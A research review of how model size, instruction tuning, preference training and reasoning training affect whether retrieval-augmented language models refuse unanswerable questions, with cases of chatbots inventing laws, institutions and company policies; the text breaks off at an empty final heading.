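Some organisations want to run RAG on an ordinary computer, which limits them to very small models. Mohammadian and Nemati, in *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*, built such a system on the seven Harry Potter novels. They wrote or collected 175 questions: 100 that the novels should answer, 50 on unrelated subjects, and 25 about things such as the films' actors, for which the search would return near matches. The system blocked some questions before they reached the model because their search results scored below a set minimum. They then replaced the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 1.5-billion-parameter version and kept everything else the same.

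With the larger model, correct refusals rose from 52 (69.3%) to 60 (80.0%) of the 75 questions that the novels could not answer. With both models, the minimum score accounted for 49 of the refusals. Of the 26 questions that passed it, the smaller model refused three and the larger one 11. Nearly all of the gain came from the 25 questions about Harry Potter. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to only eight questions.

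The larger model also refused about 16% of the answerable questions, compared with 1% for the smaller one, and gave fewer correct answers (6% compared with 17%). The extra refusals do not fully explain this gap, because among the questions each model answered, the larger one was right about 9% of the time and the smaller one about 21%. Mohammadian and Nemati developed the prompt and settings on the smaller model and reused them unchanged for the larger one, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

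They attribute the ability to refuse near matches to model size, not prompt design. In the last four versions of their system, the small model kept answering 56 to 64% of the near-match questions, and a stricter instruction raised its own refusals only from 12% to about 15%. But they didn't vary the prompt for the larger model. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, three models with up to 8 billion parameters almost entirely stopped answering near matches when instructed to refuse. So prompts may make little difference only in the very smallest models.

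Comparing two model sizes can show that one refuses more than the other, but not that refusal keeps rising with size. The researchers acknowledge this and say they are not claiming a general law. Pandey's figures show that a single pair can mislead, since the share of failures that were refusals fell by almost two-thirds between the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

A comparison of slightly larger models agrees with the Harry Potter study. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a RAG system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. In that system, a 7-billion-parameter model declined more of the unanswerable questions on the collection's subject than a 3-billion-parameter model, and had a lower risk score (0.24 against 0.37). The system also included separate checks on the answers, so these figures do not describe the models alone.

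### Newer families

The Minecraft test is the best recent evidence because Thakur and colleagues gave identical questions and prompts to models of several sizes from the same families. The table shows results after one search. OpenAI does not publish its models' sizes, but nano is the smaller version in each pair.

| Family | Version | Correct refusals | Accuracy score on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
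| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| | 12 billion | 57.7% | 62.5% |
| | 27 billion | 71.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3, without thinking | 4 billion | 50.7% | 60.1% |
| | 8 billion | 35.0% | 64.4% |
| | 14 billion | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| | 32 billion | 52.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | nano | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| | mini | 33.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano | 59.0% | 71.2% |
| | mini | 70.3% | 73.9% |

The accuracy score rises with each increase in model size, but the rate of correct refusals follows no common pattern. Each refusal rate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the jump in Gemma 3 at 27 billion parameters and the dip in Qwen3 at 8 billion are too large to be sampling noise.

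Gemma 3 is the strongest evidence that larger models refuse more reliably. Its largest version refused more of the unanswerable questions than its smallest and attempted more of the answerable ones (98.4% against 92.1%), so it was better at telling the two apart, not just more cautious. The strongest counterexample is GPT-4.1, whose mini version was far more accurate than the smaller nano but correctly refused only about half as often.

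Thinking changes the results for Qwen3. With it switched on, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly refused 62.9% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 52.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, correctly refused 51.7% without thinking and 58.0% with it, no better than versions a small fraction of its size.

Among Google's older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash also refused more often than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro when the context was insufficient, in the hand-labelled test by Joren and colleagues.

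Larger Gemma 3 models refuse more reliably only when they are given passages. Without retrieval, the 4-billion version correctly refused 25.7% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, the 12-billion version 9.0% and the 27-billion version 14.0%. The larger versions may be better at detecting that a passage lacks the answer, but no better at detecting when they can't answer from memory.

### Why comparing families does not isolate size

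Models from different developers learn from different text, and their developers use different examples, in different amounts, to teach them when to refuse. If one company's large model refuses more often than another company's small model, the difference may come from size or from training, and the comparison cannot show which.

Models of the same size can differ widely in how often they refuse. The Minecraft test included 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. With thinking turned off, the Qwen model correctly refused 36.0% of the unanswerable questions, about half of Gemma's 71.3%, though it was more accurate on the answerable ones. Part of that gap arises because Qwen3.5 often denies that an unfamiliar item exists, which the strict grading rule does not count as a correct refusal.

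Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they refuse. *The RAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating RAG systems, compares models from the Apertus, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families. On one dataset, all three succeeded on about 24% of the tasks. On another, when the search failed to find the answer, Apertus refused 3.9% of the time, Gemma 3 27.0% and Qwen3.5 46.3%. All three rarely refused when the search succeeded. Qwen3.5 refused most often here but least often in the Minecraft test, so even the ranking of families depends on the test.

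Results on related tasks are also mixed. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) covers questions that a robot must answer from what it sees. Within two Qwen families, larger models refused unanswerable questions more often, but larger models from other families did not reliably do better. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), which includes questions answered from memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often when a question seemed hard, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models all refused more often on harder questions.

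Those results, obtained without retrieval, would be a poor guide to choosing a model for RAG. Gemini 3 Flash correctly refused only 3.7% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions without retrieval, but 71.3% when given five passages.

Pandey's explanation for the uneven refusals of Qwen2.5 suggests that even comparing models from one family does not isolate the effect of size. To do that, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text and the same examples of refusal. They would then need to compare how often the models answer when they should refuse, with each model adjusted to wrongly refuse answerable questions at the same rate. Otherwise, a model that refuses more often in general could appear better at recognizing when to refuse.

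## How do instruction tuning and later training change refusal?

Comparing a model before and after a training step shows how that step changes refusal, because the model's size and original training text stay the same.

Developers usually start with a base model and then train it in up to three further steps. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, often with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model tasks such as mathematics problems and rewards it when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. The first two steps mostly make models refuse more often, except when a question's context lacks a fact the model needs. Training a model to reason at length tends to reduce refusals, but results with retrieved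 passages are mixed.

### Base and instruction-tuned models in 2024

An early comparison suggested that RAG systems might do better with base models. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 2,889 questions from Natural Questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA, and supplied one to ten Wikipedia passages with each question. They prompted the models to extract the answer from the passages and to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it.

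The base models scored 20% higher on average than the instruction-tuned models. The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly with five passages. The last column shows results with the chat template, the markers developers use during tuning to separate instructions from replies. Falcon has no fixed template.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned with template |
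|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.2% | 46.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.0% | 15.7% | 34.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 57.0% | 54.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 45.6% | 38.4% | – |

The main exception was Mistral on Natural Questions, where the tuned version without the template usually scored higher.

Tuned models, however, generally refused more often than their base versions. When given a single TriviaQA passage that lacked the answer, the tuned Llama 2 without its template replied "NO-RES" 30.2% of the time, while the base version seldom did. The tuned Mistral with its template reached 43.0% on Natural Questions. These rates are still low, and not every tuned model improved. Llama 2 with its template rarely refused, and Falcon hardly ever did in either version. Most models also refused less often as the number of passages grew, as in the later Minecraft test.

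A model that refuses more readily can score lower here because the accuracy score gives no credit for a correct refusal. With one passage per TriviaQA question, the search found a passage containing the answer 39.2% of the time, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly could score at most 39.2%. The base Llama 2 scored 55.9%, which means at least 16.7 percentage points came from questions it should have refused. It scored almost the same, 55.6%, with no passages at all. Under strict grounding, much of its apparent advantage comes from correct answers to questions it should have refused.

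Cuconasu and colleagues then removed the instruction to refuse. With five passages, the tuned Llama 2's score on TriviaQA rose from 46.1% to 55.1%, while the base version's rose only from 61.2% to 62.2%. The base model's lead shrank from 15 points to 7, so about half of the original lead came from the tuned model following that instruction more readily.

The researchers conclude from the remaining gap that tuning harms a model's ability to use passages. The required format may explain part of the gap. Replies on Natural Questions were limited to 15 tokens, and the tuned models with templates tended to write long ones. An opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses up most of that limit. False refusals also lowered scores. When asked about a Microsoft tool for smaller migrations, the tuned Mistral replied "NO-RES" although the passages named Windows Easy Transfer,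 which was the base version's answer.

The models are now old, and the team ran them in compressed form. The study also treated instruction tuning and preference training as one step, so it cannot show which of the two changed refusal.

### One model at four stages

Kirichenko and colleagues separated the stages of training by using Tülu 3, a family of models whose developer released a copy after each stage. All of them start from a Llama 3.1 base model. The researchers tested them on AbstentionBench, which contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They selected 17 of the datasets after reviewing 82 existing ones, and made the other three by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems.

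The questions fall into six groups: those with no known answer, a false premise, an outdated answer, a subjective answer, an unclear intention, or a context that lacks a necessary detail. The last group is the closest to RAG, but only three of its twelve datasets supply documents. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue provide encyclopedia text, and QASPER provides computer science papers. Others ask for a diagnosis without the patient's details or pose a math problem with a number missing.

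The table shows averages across all datasets. The refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer directly, and accuracy is measured on the answerable ones.

| Stage | Refusal rate, 8 billion | Accuracy, 8 billion | Refusal rate, 70 billion | Accuracy, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Instruction tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
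| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference training raised the average refusal rate by 10 percentage points at both model sizes, and accuracy also rose. Instruction tuning raised the average refusal rate by 8 points in the larger model and lowered it by 1 in the smaller one. In most groups of questions, refusals increased during both stages, but on questions where the context was missing a detail, they fell sharply during instruction tuning and ended below the base model's level.

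Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained few questions of this kind. If most examples with a passage also have an answer, the model learns to answer questions that come with a passage. The researchers did not test this by adding such questions and retraining the model.

They mention a limitation that fits their explanation. Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline requests, and AbstentionBench includes other CoCoNot questions, none of them in the missing-detail group. Training on similar questions may therefore account for some of the improvement in the other groups, whereas the missing-detail group, which got worse, lacked that help.

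The fall also seems to contradict the 2024 comparison, in which tuned models refused more often than base models when the passages lacked the answer. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Cuconasu and colleagues told the models exactly what to reply when the answer was missing, and instruction tuning trains models to follow such directions. AbstentionBench mostly gives none. This suggests that an instruction-tuned model in the town's help service may follow a rule about missing answers but often invent an authority without one in the prompt.

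The base models' refusal rates are also hard to interpret. A base model may continue the prompt with text that avoids the question, and a grader could count that as a refusal. The grader was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was also one of the models tested. The grader's prompt included the dataset's label for whether the question should be refused, with a warning that the label might be wrong.

After the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, average refusals fell by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers makes a model worse at handling uncertain questions. Their explanation is related to the argument that ordinary test scoring rewards guesses. The drop fits their explanation, but it is small and comes from one training sequence at each model size.

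The choice of training examples seems to matter more than this last step. Meta's instruction-tuned versions of the same two base models refused 66% of the unanswerable questions at 8 billion parameters and 64% at 70 billion. The 8-billion rate is 15 percentage points higher than the finished Tülu model's. Meta used repeated rounds of instruction tuning and DPO, so the names of the training steps alone are not enough to predict how often a model will refuse.

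### Preference training with passages supplied

RefusalBench gives more direct evidence about RAG because every question comes with at least one passage. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-2 that had received only instruction tuning with versions trained with DPO. The DPO version had higher refusal accuracy at every size from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The gain was largest at 7 billion, where the DPO version scored 3.4 times as high.

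That ratio is large, but the scores are low. Even the largest DPO version reached only 19.3%, so the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version must have scored below 6%. As with the gains from model size, some of the improvement may reflect better labelling of defects.

DPO also improved accuracy on the answerable questions at every size except 7 billion parameters, so at the other sizes better refusal did not come at the expense of correct answers. The 7-billion model's refusal accuracy improved most, but its answers became less accurate, as would be expected if it had become more cautious in general.

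The result agrees with the 10-point gain from preference training in Tülu 3. However, OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 both come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the two results are not fully independent. Other developers' preference data could reward confident answers instead. The comparison supports Muhamed and colleagues' conclusion that refusal is trainable, but they did not examine which preference pairs produced the improvement.

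### Training models to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. From Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek R1 Distill, accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, while refusals of unanswerable questions fell from 66% to 46%. From Qwen 2.5 32B to s1.1, accuracy rose from 75% to 80%, while these refusals fell from 71% to 43%.

The paper describes this as an average drop of 24%, but the figure is in percentage points, since it is the average of falls of 20 and 28 points. Relative to their original refusal rates, the models refused about 35% less often.

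Refusals also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects such training is meant to improve. One problem asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall when it was 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had deleted information needed to solve it. In its reasoning, s1.1 repeatedly noted that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the four answer options, and chose 6√2 metres per second without mentioning any doubt in its answer.

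Grading the reasoning as well as the final answer increased the number of refusals counted for unanswerable questions. It also increased the number for answerable ones, particularly with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Doubt expressed during reasoning is therefore an unreliable sign that a question has no answer.

The test procedure may have exaggerated the fall. The models could reason for up to about 4,000 tokens before the researchers made them answer. For s1.1, the researchers also inserted the words "Final Answer:", which may have encouraged an answer, as OpenAI's strict formatting rules did for GPT-5.2.

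The cause is also less clear than the small decline in Tülu 3 might suggest. DeepSeek R1 Distill's 20-point fall cannot show how reinforcement learning affects refusal, because the model learned from text written by a larger reasoning model, not directly from verifiable rewards. It may have learned to end with a definite answer by copying that text.

Letting a model reason for longer is different from training it to reason. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its refusals did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and declined on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no steady pattern. On science questions with missing information, it refused 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

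In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 use up to 4,096 tokens for thinking, and its refusal accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. This does not contradict the 24-point drop, because they gave the same trained model more time to reason, while AbstentionBench compared models before and after reasoning training. Their result also comes from a single model, and they describe its family as extensively trained in refusal.

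### Do newer reasoning models still refuse less?

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with six pairs of models, including newer ones from the Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1 families. Half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench and half were grade-school mathematics problems, some with a necessary number removed. They told the models that information might be missing and to decline to answer if it was, which Kirichenko and colleagues did not do in their main test.

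The weakness persisted despite this instruction. Reasoning models were worse at refusing unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, while the instruction-tuned models were better at refusing. Four of the six pairs drove this result. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. However, their statistical comparison uses the gap between the two scores, which would also widen if reasoning training improved answers and left refusals unchanged. This makes it weaker evidence that refusals fell than a direct comparison of refusal rates would be.

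On unanswerable questions, the models usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but they kept going. Four of the reasoning models averaged 1,261 reasoning tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. Sometimes a model estimated the missing number, for example by assuming a typical number of students for a campus, and used the estimate in its calculation. Liu and colleagues had described much the same failure in 2025.

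Most of these questions came without documents. The team also excluded questions longer than 2,048 tokens, which would rule out most full-length papers. The result is therefore good evidence that newer models still mishandle incomplete mathematics problems, but weaker evidence about a service that answers from several retrieved passages.

The Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues is closer to that situation. It compares 13 models with thinking on and off, which keeps each model's training fixed. Without retrieval, thinking significantly reduced correct refusals in eight models and significantly increased them in none. With five passages from one search, thinking could help or harm, as these examples show.

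| Model | No retrieval, thinking off | No retrieval, thinking on | One search, thinking off | One search, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.0% | 11.4% | 44.7% | 60.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 17.0% | 2.8% | 57.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 6.7% | 87.7% | 73.7% |

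Across all 13 models, thinking lowered the rate of correct refusals after one search by less than one percentage point on average, but that average combines large increases and large decreases. The rate rose in five models, all from the Qwen3 family, barely changed in one, and fell in the other seven. The near-zero effect in RefusalBench could likewise be specific to Claude Sonnet 4.

Some of these changes reflect a general shift in caution. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.0% of the answerable questions, up from 78.7%, so part of its fall in correct refusals came from answering more questions of both kinds. Such a shift explains little of the change in Gemma 4 31B, which refused 18 points fewer of the unanswerable questions but attempted less than one point more of the answerable ones. Qwen3 8B correctly refused 28 points more of the unanswerable questions and still attempted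 98.4% of the answerable ones, so thinking made it much better at telling the two kinds apart.

Turning on thinking raised correct refusals in most Qwen3 models and lowered them in all three Qwen3.5 models, though part of the Qwen3.5 decline may come from the strict grading rule on premise denials. A developer therefore cannot assume that the setting will have the same effect after an upgrade. Tests without documents are also an unreliable guide to its effect with documents. Thinking lowered Qwen3 30B's score by about 38 points when the model answered from memory, but raised it by 16 when the model had passages to check.

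## What do models invent about institutions and regulations, and what has followed?

People buy tickets and file court documents relying on invented rules, but a missed-refusal rate counts these answers the same as any other unsupported answer. Models invent five main kinds of things about institutions and rules: a body that does not exist, a role or power that a real body lacks, a law or regulation that does not exist, a provision wrongly attributed to a real law, and a policy that a company never adopted.

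### From a law school to a refund policy

Alaska's state courts spent a year building a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), to guide people through probate, the process of settling a dead person's estate. The developers wanted it to use only its knowledge base, but when they asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. Perlo (2026) reports in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, an NBC News article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, that the team had trouble with such inventions whichever model it used. The knowledge base held probate documents, so it probably had no source for this question, and a law school is an easy guess because every other American state has one. The courts released AVA in January 2026 after delays, according to the Court Leader's Advantage Podcast (2026). The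 Alaska Court System's help page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, states that AVA covers only probate estates in Alaska.

*Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) audits a service that answers from World Bank documents. One question was which kinds of electrification "the UAF" finances. The model said the initials stood for the US Agency for International Development, which they do not fit, and wrongly answered as if that agency ran the programme. GPT-5, using the same search system, replied that its passages did not mention the UAF. The search had probably missed the document that mentioned it.

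*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions, without any documents, and checked each section of law the models cited against a database of Thai statutes. Of the 19,815 citations to sections that do not exist, 16,209 (82%) named a law that is not in the statute book, and the other 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law. Two fairly small Nvidia models produced most of the invented laws, so the 82% is weak evidence about models in general.

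A model can also misstate a real law. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, gives the example of citing Article 1062 of China's Civil Code as the rule on a couple's joint debts, when it covers their joint property. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for business owners told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal there. The city had promoted the chatbot as drawing on more than 2,000 of its own web pages, which suggests that it used retrieval. The search results for those questions are not public, so the pages may have lacked the rules or the model may have misread them.

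The best-known case of an invented policy involves Air Canada. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not give such discounts retroactively. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. The chatbot's reply had linked to an Air Canada page with the correct policy, so a source existed, but it is unknown whether the chatbot had retrieved that page before answering.

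In April 2025, an AI support agent for Cursor, a code editor, told customers that a subscription covered only one device. The company had no such policy, and one of its founders publicly corrected the reply. Here too, it is unknown whether the agent had searched any documents.

### Why a false reference looks right

A model can learn the form of a legal reference without learning which references are real. A citation to an American case gives a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, and a page number. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false citations, creates non-existent cases by altering one of these parts. A reader has to look the case up to notice the change, unless the new value is implausible.

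When a law's articles are numbered consecutively, a wrong citation can pass a check that the article exists. China's Civil Code has 1,260 articles, so a reference to Article 1300, another of the examples in *LexAgentHallu*, fails that check. But a model that guesses a number from 1 to 1,260 will cite a real article, and only someone who reads the article will discover that it concerns something else. *LexAgentHallu* also lists a smaller version of this error, in which the law and article are correct but the paragraph is wrong.

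Regular names have a similar effect, as with the Municipal Short-Stay Authority in the constructed example.

Models seem to cite court decisions less accurately than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the authorities that models cited in written exam answers and judged 66.9% of the references to precedents false, compared with 14.8% of those to laws. The paper concludes that the models know precedents less well. Numbering may explain part of the gap, since a wrong article number often matches a real article, while a wrong date or case number usually matches nothing. The models tested, which included o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

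### What retrieval changes

The strongest recent models rarely invent Thai laws, even from memory. In the test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. At the other extreme, 53.0% of the sections that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cited did not exist. However, Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that false citations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

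The Thai test also gave the models a tool for searching the law. With it, all 13 proprietary models invented no sections or almost none. Several small models rarely or never used the tool, and up to 23.8% of the sections they cited still did not exist. A user could easily assume that these models had searched the law before answering.

These rates cover only references that could be checked. The researchers left out citations to ministerial regulations because they could not tell from their database whether a regulation exists, so an invented "Regulation 14/2019" might not have counted. A section can also exist without supporting the answer. With the search tool, only 36 to 61% of the sections the proprietary models cited were ones the court had relied on, although many of the others may have been relevant.

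*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval changes the typical legal error from making up whole citations to citing real documents that are out of date or incomplete. The Thai results fit the first half of this argument, since searching nearly eliminated references to non-existent laws. The second kind of error is harder to count because someone has to read each source.

In the 2024 paper *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that used RAG, some of which their vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. For 17 to 33% of the queries, the tools gave answers that were false or cited sources that did not support them. Demir compares this with an earlier result in which general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. The two figures come from different studies, so the gap is only a rough guide to how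 much retrieval helped. The vendors have presumably changed their products since then.

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, March 2026) tests newer models on the same problem. It contains 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and 4,876 passages from a handbook for judges. Butler and Butler combined two language models with three embedding models for the search. The table shows how often each search found the passage the question was based on, and how often each language model gave an answer its retrieved passages did not support.

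| Embedding model | Right passage found | Unsupported answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unsupported answers, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 5% | 3% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 4% | 13% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 8% | 18% |

Butler and Butler conclude that failed searches trigger many hallucinations. GPT-5.2's results support this, with unsupported answers to 3% of the questions when it used the best search and to 13% and 18% when it used the two weaker ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate varied much less. Whether a search found the right passage cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's results, because the two weaker searches found it about equally often. The passages that a search returns instead of the right one may also matter, as in the comparisons between near matches and unrelated text.

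Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, the company that makes the Kanon embedder, and they used GPT-5.2 to grade all the answers, including GPT-5.2's own. Following strict grounding, they also count correct but unsupported answers as hallucinations. Averaged over the three searches, their hallucination rates were 5.7% for Gemini and 11.3% for GPT-5.2. These are lower than the rates for the 2024 tools, but they come from different questions and a bare test system, so they do not show that the commercial tools have improved.

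### An audit of a United Nations service

The audit by Dandapani and colleagues, published in July 2026, is unusual because it tested a service that an institution was preparing to release. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN organisations, had built the service on Apertus, an openly available Swiss model. UNICC carried out the audit with EPFL, a Swiss university that helped develop Apertus. The researchers also asked GPT-5 the same questions, using the same search system and documents.

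The researchers used a language model to write 496 questions that were close to the documents' subject but that the documents didn't answer. The model took a fact from a document, altered it, and wrote a question about the altered version. The researchers then searched the whole collection with three embedding models, retrieving ten passages with each, and kept the question only if none of the passages answered it. A person checked 30 of the questions and agreed that 28 couldn't be answered from the document they came from. Another 200 questions were general trivia unrelated to the World Bank.

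| | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | |
| Refused, close to the subject | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Refused, trivia | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| **Answerable questions** | | |
| Refused, one fact needed | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Refused, linked passages | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Correct, one fact needed | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Correct, linked passages | 58.5% | 85.7% |

GPT-5 refused about 50 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than Apertus. Both rarely refused answerable questions, so general caution alone does not explain the gap. GPT-4o was the only model used to classify which replies to the unanswerable questions were refusals, and its labels matched a person's on 70 of 80 replies. Errors at that rate could shift the percentages somewhat but not produce a 50-point gap.

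When asked a trivia question about the name of Richard Wilson's character in the British sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*, Apertus replied that the documents did not contain the answer, then wrote that the character was "definitely" Martin Plimpington. The correct name is Victor Meldrew. A user can at least see from such a reply that no document supports the invented name. The answers to questions close to the subject were more deceptive. When asked how a livestock project in Nigeria deals with climate change, Apertus described a different Nigerian project and cited a real file, so a user who glanced at the citation would think the answer was well founded.

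Apertus also misused real sources when the questions were answerable. One question asked how much support three African countries had received. The figures were in the documents, but Apertus attributed Comoros's grant to Madagascar and Mozambique's grant to Comoros. In another case, it denied that the documents recorded the approval of a digital project in Sierra Leone, although one did.

The audit also included 110 questions with a false premise, such as the claim that the UAF funds both on-grid and off-grid electrification, when it funds only on-grid electrification. Apertus corrected 7.3% of these premises and GPT-5 corrected 18.2%. Dandapani and colleagues count the rest, 92.7% and 81.8%, as accepted. These rates probably overstate the problem, because a model can refuse without correcting or accepting the premise, as GPT-5 did in the UAF case.

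The two systems also often failed when the premise was true. Apertus then answered only 15 of the 110 questions correctly and GPT-5 only 24, while GPT-5 without any documents answered 74. The search seems to have missed the necessary passage for many of these questions, so the test measures how the systems handle missing evidence as much as how they handle false premises. When the questions that each system could answer with a true premise were asked with a false one, both systems left it uncorrected about half the time (8 of 15 cases for Apertus and 13 of 24 for GPT-5).

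Dandapani and colleagues attribute the overall gap to the software and safety training around Apertus, not to the base model, but their comparison cannot establish this. Both models used the same search system, so the difference probably lies in the models themselves. However, the audit did not separate the effects of each model's base training from those of later training. Apertus also had by far the lowest refusal rate of the three model families in *The RAT*, so the result is not unique to this service.

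### When one law refers to another

A search can find the right law and still miss the answer, because laws often leave details to other documents. South Korea's fire-safety rules have four levels: Acts, decrees, enforcement rules and technical standards. One provision classifies a floor as "windowless" if its openings total no more than a thirtieth of its floor area, but a decree on buildings defines floor area.

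*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse to answer when they have only one of the two linked provisions a question requires. GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers removed 1,076 that could be answered from the first provision alone, which left 3,395. They asked models these questions with no documents, with both provisions, and with only the first. In the last case, the correct choice was "Cannot be determined with the given information", and the researchers told the models in the prompt to pick it if the evidence was insufficient.

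| Model | Correct, no documents | Correct, both provisions | Correctly refused, first provision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |

When given both provisions, the models scored within seven points of each other. When given only the first, the four openly available models chose a definite answer about half the time, even though they had the option to refuse. This weakness would not have appeared in a test that always supplied the complete law.

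Some of these answers were probably correct from memory, since the models got more than half of the questions right without any documents. But memory is unreliable in this field because Korea reorganised its fire-safety codes in 2022. Chae and colleagues report that models trained on older text often repeat standards that no longer apply. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have contributed to its lead.

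The researchers then trained the two Qwen3 models further on legal text. Both models did better when given no documents and when given both provisions, but they refused less often when the second provision was missing. This fits the suggestion that a model that has memorised more law has more material to build an answer from. An organisation that trains a model on its own field could therefore get better answers when the search finds everything needed, but more invented answers when it doesn't.

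Demir found a similar result in American case law, using 5,314 excerpts from court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none". Six language models still chose a holding in 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of these items. All the holdings offered were real, so the study tested whether models cite the wrong authority, not whether they invent one. Demir used mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings and allowed them to reply only with a letter, so they could not express doubt.

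Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the 1,670 items, but it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the items that did contain the correct holding. All six language models wrongly answered "none" less than 8% of the time.

### A readable text with a legal error

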